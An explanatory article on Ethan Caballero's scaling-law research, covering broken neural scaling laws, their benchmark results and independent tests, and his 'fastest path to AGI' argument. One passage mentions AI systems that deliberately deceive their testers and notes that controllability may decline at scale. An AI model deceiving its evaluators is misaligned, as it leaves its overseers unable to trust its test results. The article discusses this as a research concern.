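# Ethan Caballero's predictions about AI scaling and Broken Neural Scaling Laws

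## Who Ethan Caballero is and why he argues for scale

Ethan Caballero is a machine-learning researcher at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He studies neural scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a neural network's performance to quantities that developers increase, such as the computing power used in training (compute), the amount of training data, or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). He is known for the slogan "scale is all you need" and for the broken neural scaling law, a formula he and three co-authors proposed in 2022 to predict how networks improve, stall or get worse as they grow.

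Caballero came to scaling from work on out-of-distribution generalization, the problem of training a model that still works on data that differ from its training data. Most of the earlier papers that Mila lists under his name concern this problem. One of them examined image classifiers that must learn new categories from a few examples, and found that their performance followed power laws as the pretraining data grew. In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, a 2022 podcast interview with Michaël Trazzi, Caballero recalled first hearing about scaling laws at a 2017 talk by Ian Goodfellow. He stayed neutral until about mid-2019, when the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki told him that scaling was going to take over everything. Caballero was a master's student at the time of the interview and went on to a doctorate at Mila, with Irina Rish and David Krueger among his supervisors.

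He also helped organise the first neural scaling laws workshop, held in Montreal in October 2021, and spoke at it. Rish's laboratory co-organised *The 8th workshop on Neural Scaling Laws* (2025), held in San Diego in December 2025. The slogan spread through shirts after Jordi Armengol-Estapé, a Mila intern who got his enthusiasm for scaling from Caballero, printed one with the words "scale is all you need" and "AGI is coming". Caballero tweeted a picture of it, and Rish had more made and sold them to raise money for scaling research.

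The technical work is in two papers. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presented the formula, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2023. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to cases where several quantities vary at once. The earlier paper lists Caballero's affiliations as Mila and McGill University, and the later one lists them as Mila and the University of Montreal. Priyank Jaini is the only author of the later paper from Google DeepMind.

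### Scaling laws in numbers

The simplest scaling law is a power law, y = b·x^(-c), where x is the quantity that grows, y is a measure of error, and b and c are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Suppose a network misclassifies 40% of test images after training on 1 million images, 20% after 10 million and 10% after 100 million. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error. If x is the number of images in millions, b is 40 and c is about 0.30, because 10^(-0.30) is about one half.

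Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log b − c·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −c. On ordinary axes, the same results drop steeply and then seem to level off, so steady progress looks as if it has nearly stopped. On logarithmic axes, they lie on a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler.

Fitting a scaling law means choosing its constants so that the curve passes close to existing results. Extrapolating is riskier, because it means reading the curve at scales larger than any used in the fit. A second formula, y = 2 + 38·x^(-0.324), gives an error that never falls below 2%, however much data the network sees. For the three training sets above it gives 40%, 20% and 10.5%, and ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference between it and the pure power law. At a trillion images, though, the power law predicts an error of 0.6% and the second formula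 predicts 2.4%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a scaling law. It is even weaker evidence when the formula is flexible, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can fit any smooth curve given enough segments.

Scaling laws are useful in practice because they take some of the risk out of expensive training runs. Cheap, small experiments predict how the large model will perform, according to *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025).

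A scaling law can predict upstream or downstream performance, and that choice matters as much as how accurate the prediction is. Upstream performance is performance on the pretraining task, measured on held-out data from the same source. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that task is predicting the next word. Downstream performance is performance on the tasks people care about, such as answering exam questions or writing code. Caballero told The Inside View that "we don't really care about upstream that much" and that it was just the first thing researchers had learned to predict. Downstream performance is harder to predict because scores can stay at the level of random guessing over a long range of model sizes and then climb, or improve for a while and then decline.

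In 2022 it was respectable to think that such scores could not be forecast. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had just published a paper on how surprising the abilities of large models can be, and Caballero said in the interview that he did not believe it. More researchers now share his view that the scores can be predicted. Gadre and colleagues predict downstream results as well as upstream loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of benchmark accuracy, provided that the ratio of training tokens (words or pieces of words) to parameters stays fixed. This restriction matters because the ratio is one of the things developers most like to change.

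### Kaplan and Chinchilla

Caballero and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and others, which modelled test error as a power law in training set size, plus a constant. It became mainstream in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the upstream loss of language models falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters. Based on their curves, they recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In Caballero's summary, a billionfold increase in compute called for a millionfold increase in parameters but only a thousandfold increase in data.

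In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned the advice, finding that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if compute increases a billionfold, both should increase about 32,000-fold. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with about as much compute on far less data.

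Part of the explanation was how Kaplan's group had run its experiments. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that their setup understated the best performance a model could reach, especially for models that needed few training steps. By the same argument, runs on small datasets looked worse than they should have, so adding data seemed to help more than it did.

In 2026 Chinchilla is still the usual reference point, but researchers treat its ratio of tokens to parameters as less exact than it first seemed. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, compared earlier studies and found that they disagree on the best ratio, and that the answer can change with the equation, training setup and optimisation method used. Many developers also deliberately train a smaller model on more data than Chinchilla would recommend, because a smaller model costs less to run. Kaplan's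 lines were straight over several orders of magnitude and the advice that came with them was still wrong, which is a reason to be careful about trusting straight lines.

### The fastest-path argument

Caballero's case for scale starts from the observation that methods that do best in small experiments often lose in large ones. Power laws can show why. Suppose the percentage error of method A follows 30·x^(-0.1) and that of method B follows 40·x^(-0.2), where x is compute in some unit. At one unit, A's error is 30% and B's is 40%. The curves cross at about 18 units, and at 1,000 units A's error is 15% and B's is 10%. A laboratory that has only one unit of compute will publish A. Caballero and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers by Ilya Tolstikhin and others in 2021 as a real case. In the interview, Caballero complained that a great many conference papers offer some built-in assumption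 that helps on a tiny academic budget, with no test of whether it would still help a trillion-parameter model.

In the slides for their ICLR presentation, *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argue that although several paths lead to AGI, only the fastest matters, "because economic/military competition is selecting for it", and so it is the one people will actually deploy. A slower, safer design offers no protection if it is never built.

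Caballero concluded from this that people who want AGI to turn out well should identify the fastest path to it as early as possible and then reduce the "alignment tax" on that path, meaning the extra money, extra time or lost capability involved in making a system behave as intended. He also drew a career plan from it, which was to find out which organisation would be best able to pay for supercomputers and get as many alignment researchers as possible to "infiltrate" it.

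The formula is needed because identifying the fastest path today requires predicting how present methods will perform on computers that do not exist yet. The predictions must cover downstream tasks, since developers are competing on those rather than on upstream loss. Caballero extends the point to safety, saying that "all alignment is inverse scaling problems". Inverse scaling means that a measure gets worse as models grow, and he includes measures that improve first and worsen later. His examples are interpretability, or how well people can understand what goes on inside a model, and controllability. Both might rise for a long time and then fall once a system's concepts go beyond human comprehension. If someone invents a remedy, a reliable curve is the only way to predict whether it will still work at a trillion parameters.

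There is good evidence that rankings change with scale, but the step from "fastest" to "beneficial" has weaker support. According to the slides, the fastest path to *maximally beneficial* AGI is the one that scales best on all the downstream evaluations that matter, for both capabilities and alignment. But the economic and military pressures Caballero describes reward capability first. A design could lead on every test that customers and armies pay for and trail on honesty, and competition would then favor a different path from the one recommended in the slides. The alignment tax is the size of the gap between those paths. Caballero gives a reason to look for ways to lower it, but no reason to expect that it will be low enough for a developer in a race to accept.

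Caballero also acknowledged that nobody knows which test to plot on a scaling curve for a system that deliberately deceives its testers. He credited this point to the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, and said he expected deceptive AI to be "really hard". He was less troubled by Trazzi's suggestion that better prediction might simply speed up the race. He answered that work on alignment needs the formula as much as work on capabilities does, and that without it most alignment research will be contrived. When Trazzi replied that Kaplan or someone else would find such a formula anyway, Caballero said he didn't know, and pointed to the Anthropic paper, which described the abilities of large models as unpredictable, a claim he did not believe.

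### Could rules slow the race?

The argument depends most on the premise about competition, which can be challenged because governments and companies could agree to slow down, or laws could compel them to. The fastest path would then no longer be the only one that matters, and work on a slower and safer design might be worthwhile. A slowdown has serious advocates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2026, Lawfare ran a podcast interview with him about "Plan A", a detailed policy route to delaying superintelligence that he and several co-authors regard as necessary.

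Trazzi raised the idea with Caballero only as a joke, asking whether one could "throw nukes everywhere" to slow things down. Caballero replied that whoever is on the fastest path will be more powerful, enough so to deter the nukes. His reply addresses an attempt to stop the leader by force. It can be extended to an agreement that leaves somebody out, since the excluded party would gain power over those who signed. It does not address an agreement among the leaders themselves in which they can check on one another.

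Another of Caballero's claims helps the other side. He argues that the largest models need a single supercomputer with very fast connections between its parts, and that the same number of chips scattered around the world would not work. Such machines are few, expensive and hard to hide, which would help inspectors. None of this makes an agreement likely, but it does mean that the prediction of a race is a political forecast and can't be derived from scaling curves.

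### Strict and broad readings of "scale is all you need"

Scaling maximalism is the view that increasing compute, data and model size is the main route to general AI. It has a strict version and a much weaker, broad version. The strict version is that larger models and more data are enough, with methods much as they are. The broad version is that methods will keep changing, and those that make the best use of additional compute will outperform the rest.

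Nearly everything Caballero has said at greater length supports the broad reading, although the shirts suggest the strict one. The 2022 paper recommends using scaling laws to concentrate on "the best-scaling architectures, algorithms, datasets", advice that would be pointless if architecture and algorithm made no difference. In the interview he described a route to AGI in which a model with 10^15 parameters learns from all of YouTube. He saw little reason to go beyond that size. Hundreds of such models would then compete in an open-ended simulation, in the style of the researcher Kenneth Stanley, to acquire "the rest of the capabilities". This plan uses enormous amounts of compute, but it includes a stage at which making the model bigger no longer helps and a different kind of training takes over. The 2026 paper likewise treats size and data as two quantities among several, including the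 number of steps a model takes when it answers and settings such as the learning rate.

The broad reading is also easier to defend. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes pretraining as compressing the data distribution into a model, with a fidelity that depends on the model's capacity, numerical precision and the optimiser. On this account, scale can matter a great deal, but size alone is not enough.

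The broad reading can't be refuted if whatever wins is afterwards counted as the thing that scaled best. It is testable only when someone uses small experiments to predict the winner in advance.

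## How a broken neural scaling law works and how it was tested

Predicting a winner from small experiments requires a formula that can follow a curve when it changes direction. A power law can't do this because it is a single straight line on logarithmic axes. The broken neural scaling law (BNSL) joins several such lines end to end and rounds off the corners. Each rounded corner is a break, where the curve moves from one power law to another with a different slope.

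For a curve with n breaks, Caballero and colleagues write the formula as

y = a + b·x^(-c0) · ∏(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(-c_i·f_i)

The symbol ∏ means the product of one factor for each break, with i running from 1 to n. As before, y measures performance and x is the quantity that grows. Here x can also be upstream performance, in which case the formula predicts downstream results from upstream ones.

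With no breaks (n = 0), the formula reduces to y = a + b·x^(-c0), a power law plus a constant. The constant a is the limit that y approaches as x goes to infinity, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 sets the slope of the first segment. If a model starts out guessing at random, the first segment is flat, so c0 is 0 and b is the error of random guessing minus a.

Each break adds three more constants. The constant d_i gives the break's position on the x-axis, c_i gives the change in slope, and f_i gives the sharpness, where a smaller value means a sharper break. A curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants, so one break requires six and two require nine.

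When x is far below d_i, the ratio x/d_i is tiny, so the i-th factor is almost exactly 1 and the break has no effect. Once x is far above d_i, the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters, the exponents 1/f_i and f_i cancel, and the factor becomes (x/d_i)^(-c_i), which is a power law. Multiplying two power laws adds their exponents, so after the first break the slope of y − a on logarithmic axes is −(c0 + c1) instead of −c0. The sharpness f_i affects only how gradually the curve gets from one slope to the other.

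### A smooth break and a sharp one

Suppose a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0, c1 = 0.5 and d1 = 100. The curve starts flat at 1, breaks at x = 100, and then falls in proportion to 1/√x. The table gives y for a smooth break (f = 1) and a sharp one (f = 0.1).

| x | y with f = 1 | y with f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.816 | 0.99995 |
| 100 | 0.707 | 0.966 |
| 200 | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| 1,000 | 0.302 | 0.316 |
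| 10,000 | 0.0995 | 0.1000 |

By x = 10,000 the two curves are within about half a percent of each other, but they differ much more before the break. At x = 10 the smooth curve has already dropped by almost 5%, which a careful experimenter could measure. The sharp curve has dropped below 1 by just 5×10^-12, too little for any experiment on a neural network to detect. Even at x = 50, halfway to the break, the sharp curve has dropped by only 0.005%.

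### Astrophysics and a one-break precursor

Astrophysicists were already using equivalent formulas, called "smoothly broken" power laws, for instance to describe how the number of cosmic-ray electrons changes with their energy. Caballero and colleagues credit that literature with giving them the idea.

A one-break version had also appeared in machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on English text, trained them further on Python code, and measured how much extra Python data would have given the same benefit as the English. For models that were short of Python data, this amount followed a power law in both the amount of Python and the number of parameters. They then substituted this "effective data" for the dataset size in Kaplan's earlier formula for loss. The resulting formula has two terms that shrink at different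 rates as the model grows. One dominates for small models and the other for large ones, so the loss falls along one slope and then a shallower one, which is a single break.

Caballero and colleagues point out that this equation needs only an added constant to match their one-break form. They add that Hernandez and colleagues derived it in passing, did not fit it to any data, applied it only to model size, and never considered a curve with several breaks. That account seems fair. The 2022 paper's contribution was to propose the form for almost everything and then test it.

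### What the earlier formulas cannot express

The paper compares BNSL with four alternatives, labelled M1 to M4. The labels come from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which introduced M4 and took the other three from earlier work. In the table, g and h are extra constants and r is the error of random guessing.

| Formula | Equation | Inflection point | Double descent |
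|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | y = b·x^(-c) | no | no |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(-c) | no | no |
| M3 | y = a + b·(1/x + g)^c | no | no |
| M4 | (y − a)/(r − y)^h = b·x^(-c) | yes | no |
| BNSL | as above | yes | yes, with two breaks |

In double descent, error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model or its dataset grows. An inflection point is where a curve on ordinary axes switches between bending downwards and bending upwards. A model's performance passes through one if it is stuck at guessing level, then improves faster and faster, and finally levels off.

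M2 cannot describe error that rises, or a slow start followed by a sudden improvement. Its slope is −b·c·x^(-c-1), which is negative for every x, so error always falls. The slope changes at a rate of b·c·(c+1)·x^(-c-2), which is positive for every x, so each extra image or parameter helps less than the one before it. The same argument covers M1, which is M2 with a = 0, and a slightly longer calculation covers M3. These limits matter in practice because curves that begin flat are common, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also notes.

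Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built M4 to handle learning curves that start flat. They had simulated a simple classifier on artificial data with a known best possible error. Its error stayed near random guessing at first, then fell rapidly, and then followed a power law. M2 extrapolated well only from data in the power-law stage, while M4, which is S-shaped, could handle data from all three stages. M4 still can't produce double descent, where error falls, rises and falls again, because its equation gives exactly one size x for each error y, and a double descent curve has the same error at several sizes.

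BNSL has no such restriction, because c_i can be negative. With c0 = 0.5, c1 = −0.8 and c2 = 0.8, the successive slopes are −0.5, +0.3 and −0.5, which produces double descent. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL with two breaks to published data from translation models whose error shows double descent as the models get wider, then extrapolated the fit to held-out widths. A single break can produce an inflection point if it is sharp enough. In the worked example, the curve with f = 0.1 has an inflection point near x = 120, and the curve with f = 1 has none. The paper's main real example of an inflection point is a small network learning four-digit addition.

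### The benchmark

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the curve that best fits the existing data may not extrapolate best. They trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and fitted M2 to its errors. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the errors beyond a billion examples. They therefore published a benchmark that scores formulas only on extrapolation.

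The vision part has 72 tasks. Six networks, two sizes from each of three families, train on growing portions of a Google collection of 300 million images. Each network then sorts pictures from one of four smaller datasets after seeing 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. Of the 20 language tasks, five measure loss in translation, five measure loss in next-word prediction, and ten come from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. In every case x is the amount of training data.

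The benchmark splits each curve at half its largest x value. It fits the formula to the points up to the split and tests its predictions on the points above it. For translation, this leaves one point to predict, at 512 million sentence pairs, from results at up to 256 million.

The score is the root mean squared log error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted values at the held-out points. An error of 0.01 means that predictions are typically off by about 1%, whether the true values are large or small.

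To fit BNSL, Caballero and colleagues first tried a grid of possible values for all the constants, then used a standard curve-fitting routine to adjust the best combination and reduce the error further. The routine minimised the gap between the predicted and actual values of log(y + 1), which is numerically more stable than log(y). When y is small, this comes close to measuring absolute differences, while the benchmark scores relative ones, so the mismatch probably didn't help BNSL's results.

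BNSL extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 vision tasks (69.44%), followed by M4 on 10 (13.89%). It was also best on 15 of the 20 language tasks (75%), compared with 10% for the next best formulas.

In one block of tasks, six networks had to identify bird species from ten pictures of each. The best rival's error ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, and BNSL's from 1.1% to 3.0%. BNSL had the lower error on every network except the larger of the two vision transformers, where its error was 1.69% and M4's was 1.51%.

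BNSL did much worse in some of the comparisons it lost. An earlier version of the paper gives its error on a BIG-Bench unit conversion test as 0.057, almost forty times M3's. On one network's results for Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, BNSL's error was 0.163 and M4's was 0.137, so neither was accurate. But on another Caltech101 task, BNSL's error was 0.019 and the best rival's was 0.165. "From eyeballing" the plots, Caballero and colleagues attribute the bad cases to curves whose last fitted point lies near or before a break, with too few points for the software to tell a break from noise. This explanation is plausible, particularly for BIG-Bench, whose curves Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had already described as noisy.

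A count of wins doesn't show how large these differences are. In a 2022 workshop abstract, Caballero and colleagues described BNSL's extrapolations as often an order of magnitude more accurate than those of other formulas. The earlier version of the full paper reports a much smaller average improvement, with BNSL's error at 0.86 times that of the previous best method. Both statements can be true, since a few tenfold improvements and a few bad failures could average out to a 14% reduction in error. Somebody choosing a formula for a single expensive training run should care more about the average.

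The benchmark also tests only short extrapolations. Predicting performance when the data doubles is a reasonable way to rank formulas, but Caballero wants to know what will happen at a trillion parameters. For longer extrapolations, the paper relies on separate examples in its appendix. In one, BNSL predicts GPT-4's performance on OpenAI's internal code from models trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute. That is an impressive range, but the example has only one held-out point and gives no score for any rival formula.

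### Can it fit anything?

One objection is that fitting a smooth curve proves very little if the formula is flexible enough to fit any smooth curve. Caballero and colleagues concede the flexibility but reply that the formula usually needs few breaks and that it predicts points that were not used to fit it.

The second half of the reply is good. Excess flexibility normally makes extrapolation worse, because the spare constants fit noise, which throws the curve off beyond the data. BNSL with one break has six constants and M2 has three. If the extra three were only fitting noise, BNSL should have lost on most of the 72 vision tasks, but it won on 50. Caballero's group also published its code and described its fitting, which is better than the usual practice in the field. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 came with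 analysis code.

"Usually small" is harder to assess, because somebody has to choose the number of breaks. The paper suggests holding out the few largest points available for fitting, trying different numbers of breaks on the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-out points. This is sound, because it never uses the final test points. The paper recommends the same method for choosing a crop point, below which the data is discarded. Cropping can make sense when a curve has a very sharp break early on and a gentle one later, because the points before the sharp break may not help predict what comes next. In other cases the earlier points are indispensable. In one of the paper's examples, where a model learns to imitate another that has been given a prompt, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break.

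Whoever fits the curve chooses where it begins and how many breaks it has. The paper describes its procedure as "one way to go about" the choice, which does not mean that every plot followed it. Unless otherwise stated, each plot also covers only the area around a single break, so a small number of breaks partly reflects how much of the curve is plotted. The scores for M1 to M4 came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, whose rule was to fit everything below the halfway mark. If Caballero's group cropped any of the benchmark curves, the comparison was slightly unfair to the rivals.

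Some evidence suggests that these choices matter. BNSL won 55% of the language tasks in the earlier version of the paper and 75% in the final version, though the formula and the benchmark had not changed. The final version adds the advice on choosing breaks and crop points, so better fitting is the most likely reason for the improvement. That may well be legitimate, but if fitting alone caused a change that large, the win rate reflects the fitter's skill as well as the formula's merit. M4 had itself won more than 70% of the vision tasks when its only competitors were M1 to M3.

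The GPT-3 examples are weaker evidence than the benchmark. OpenAI had published results for eight sizes of the model. Caballero and colleagues fitted the curve to the smallest seven and predicted the largest, which has more than ten times as many parameters as the next largest. A curve with one break has six constants, so seven points can barely reveal a bad fit, and the main test is the single held-out point for each task. They also chose tasks on which the method worked, explaining that on many others the results vary so much between training runs that seven points are too few. The explanation is reasonable, but readers who see only the successes can't tell how often the method works.

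An example involving the length of text a model can take in has even fewer data points. There are four, and at least one is held out, which leaves at most three for fitting, too few to determine six constants. Even a power law plus a constant, with no break, would normally pass exactly through them.

These thin cases matter because Caballero and colleagues wanted to make a broad claim. In the earlier version, they put a "relatively high probability" on smoothly broken power laws being the true form of the scaling behavior of everything that involves neural networks, and they invited others to disprove this. Nobody could do so without a limit on the number of breaks, because any smooth curve that seemed to contradict the claim could be fitted by adding another break. The claim becomes testable once someone fixes the number of breaks in advance or penalizes each one.

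Two later papers use BNSL as a baseline and allow it exactly one break: *RoboJEPA* (2026), on models for robots, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) chose between plain and broken laws with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each constant. The broken form scored better when the amount of data grew, but a power law that levels off was enough when the number of parameters grew. Caballero and colleagues also made the formula slightly less flexible in their 2026 paper. Where a curve turns from falling to rising, the change in slope determines the sharpness, f, so f is no longer a free constant.

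## Whether the formula can predict a change before it happens

In early 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers can predict a large model's upstream loss but not which specific abilities it will have. Other researchers that year described many such abilities as "emergent", because small models lacked them and larger ones seemed to acquire them suddenly. Caballero didn't believe these changes were unpredictable, and later that year he proposed BNSL as a formula that could extrapolate them. Critics replied that it works well enough within one stretch of a curve but can't predict when the next break will come.

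The two sides partly meant different things by "emergence." Caballero and colleagues define it as any scaling behavior with at least one break, so every plot in their paper shows emergence, including those with gentle, unsurprising bends. The critics had in mind extreme cases, in which the slope changes a lot and the break is very sharp.

### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues tested one of these extreme cases. They trained a small, single-block transformer to add four-digit numbers, using datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples. At each size, they averaged more than 1,000 training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The curve shifts to a much steeper power law at about 415 examples.

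BNSL extrapolated this curve accurately only when the fitted points included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the dataset size at which the break occurs. The formula therefore predicted how the change would continue once it was well under way. The largest dataset had 1,008 examples, so the prediction reached at most 40% beyond the largest fitted dataset.

Random variation between runs might have caused the failure, so Caballero and his coauthors also ran a simulation without it. They took the fitted curve as the true curve, generated points exactly on it, and fitted the formula again. This imitates averaging over infinitely many runs. The fit still failed unless some points came from datasets of at least about 415 examples, the size at which the break occurs.

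"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" draws three conclusions. If a break is sharp enough, perfect extrapolation requires fitted points up to a certain scale, no matter how many runs are averaged. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, no current method can extrapolate past it. And points from before a sharp break often don't help predict behavior far enough beyond it.

The first conclusion is about the limits of measurement and computing. Mathematically, exact values on any stretch of a BNSL determine the whole curve, provided that the number of breaks is known. But a sharp break's effect on earlier points can be too small for a computer to record. If the sharp curve in the earlier worked example had f = 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would have dropped by about 2.5×10^-22 a tenth of the way to the break. Standard software keeps about 16 significant digits, so it would record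 no drop.

Caballero replied to the critics that whether the formula can predict the next break depends on f, the parameter that sets how gradual the break is. When f is large, the break affects the curve early enough to be predicted, though this takes a very large number of training runs. The formula can't predict when a break with a small f will come.

A sharp break is much harder to detect in advance than a smooth one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose results vary by 10% from run to run, and an experimenter wants a drop to be three times the standard error before treating it as real. Halfway to the break, the smooth curve in the worked example (f = 1) has dropped by 18%, which three runs are enough to detect. The sharp curve (f = 0.1) has dropped by 0.005%, which would take about 38 million runs to detect. Both numbers of runs are minimums for predicting the change, because working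 out where a drop will lead is harder than detecting it.

Caballero fully concedes the critics' point about sharp breaks. His answer for smooth breaks is good in principle, but it requires many repeated training runs. That was feasible for addition, where each run took less than two hours on one chip, but nobody can train a leading language model a thousand times. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that organizations with more compute may end up with more foresight than universities.

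In *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Caballero recommended BNSL over S-shaped curves for forecasting benchmark scores. The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that, to a first approximation, this meant finding the last straight segment on logarithmic axes and extending it. He added that this approximation leaves out gradual changes in slope, and that the benchmark data he was looking at seemed too noisy for the method. His description fits the addition result well. BNSL improves on extending a straight line mainly when a smooth break is already in progress.

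### Independent tests

Other groups have since compared BNSL with their own methods. The most extensive comparison is in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, by researchers in South Korea and Germany. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some of them with breaks or rising stretches. Given the first part of a real curve, the transformer produces a range of likely continuations with probabilities. The table shows average errors on held-out points. It uses the same measure as the earlier benchmark, so 0.04 means predictions are typically off by about 4%.

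| Curves | BNSL | M4 | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image classification | 0.0406 | 0.0415 | 0.0280 |
| 44 language | 0.0223 | 0.0249 | 0.0194 |
| 16 double descent | 0.0468 | 0.0910 | 0.0335 |
| 192 language-model training (ColPret) | 0.0998 | 0.0410 | 0.0271 |

BNSL had a lower average error than the four older formulas in the first three rows. On image tasks, its average error was only 2% lower than M4's, even though it performed best on 69% of the 72 tasks. On double descent, which M4 can't represent, BNSL had about half M4's error. On ColPret, it had the highest error of any method in the main comparison, and even a plain power law had a lower error (0.0732).

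The trained transformer was more accurate than BNSL in every row, but its designers did not try to make it predict every break. If error is falling at the end of the visible part of a curve, they assume that it will keep falling, because "almost anything could happen" and guessing at breaks would make the predictions worse. If error is rising, they assume that it will eventually fall again, as it has in past cases of double descent, whereas BNSL would extend the rise forever. So a break can be predicted before it appears in a curve's data, using knowledge of other curves that have already had one.

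*RoboJEPA*, a study of models that predict what a robot will see next, tested longer extrapolations. The researchers fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. BNSL's prediction error was half that of a power law plus a constant on footage from a real robot (1.0 against 2.0, in thousandths) and about half in simulated kitchens (1.8 against 3.7). But a formula whose slope changes steadily, with no break, did better than BNSL on both (0.6 and 1.4). That formula has four constants, compared with six for BNSL with one break.

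The same study illustrates the critics' worry. The models' prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew, yet no model could push an object toward a target until training compute reached about 10^22 operations. Beyond that point, models began to succeed regardless of size. Anyone who had plotted only the success rates of models trained with less compute would have had only zeros to extrapolate from.

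### How predictable are downstream scores?

The evidence on language models is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports the most discouraging result. It reexamines the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues studied and checks whether performance follows a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed pretraining loss. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to tell.

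The pattern also depended on how the researchers set up the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance changed direction in one group's results and improved cleanly in another's. On a different test, changing the text used to measure pretraining loss reversed which of two training datasets seemed better. A break may therefore be specific to a particular combination of model, data and test, so a forecaster can't assume it will appear at the same place in a different setup.

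The 39% figure counts only straight lines, so it isn't a failure rate for BNSL, which could fit many of the other curves. But fitting a curve afterwards doesn't show that BNSL could have predicted it. Lourie and colleagues cite the BNSL paper itself when they say that results from before a structural break can't predict what happens after it.

Some sudden jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right only 3% of the time. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get the whole answer right 59% of the time, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump in whole answers. According to Krajewski and colleagues, researchers have explained emergence both in this way and as a true structural break that occurs once the loss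 reaches a certain level. Addition seems to involve more than the choice of measure, because Caballero and colleagues still found two breaks when they plotted test loss, a smooth measure, against the number of training steps.

Forecasters have had more success when they could find a measure that changes early. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a growing practice of predicting downstream scores from pretraining loss, which works across different scales and even architectures as long as the pretraining data stay the same. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model trained with eight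 times the most compute used in the fit matched the predicted curves for both loss and downstream performance.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses tests on which small models score zero. The researchers gave models varying amounts of help and measured how accuracy depended on both help and scale. With enough hints, small models score above zero, and those scores can be extrapolated. The law fitted to them predicted the accuracy of larger models working without hints, while a law fitted only to the unaided scores predicted accuracy that was too high.

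This is the best evidence that Caballero was right to doubt that such abilities are unpredictable. But the researchers got it by changing the experiment so that the flat part of the curve was no longer flat, not by fitting a better curve to the same points. The method also depends on hints and scale affecting accuracy in a similar way, which forecasters would have to check for each new kind of test.

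### Several inputs at once

In May 2026 Caballero and colleagues proposed the Unified Neural Scaling Law (UNSL), which handles several inputs that vary at the same time. Leaving out the terms for random guessing and for settings such as the learning rate, it has this structure:

y = a + K(N, T) + B_N(N) + B_T(T) + V(N, T, D)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, D the number of distinct training examples, and a the error that no amount of scaling can remove. K is a version of BNSL in which the position of a break in one input can depend on the others. The two B terms are bottlenecks. For example, if a is 2% and B_N is 3% for a small model, no amount of training will bring its error below 5%. V is the penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. V is negligible unless training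 makes repeated passes over the same data.

UNSL extrapolated best on 14 of 23 vision tasks (60.87%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89%). It was compared with three simplified versions of UNSL and two earlier formulas, neither of which was best on any task. On ImageNet, with three inputs varying, one earlier formula's error was 0.254 and UNSL's was 0.017. The simplified versions could in theory fit the same curves as the full one, so its advantage over them suggests that the added structure improves extrapolation.

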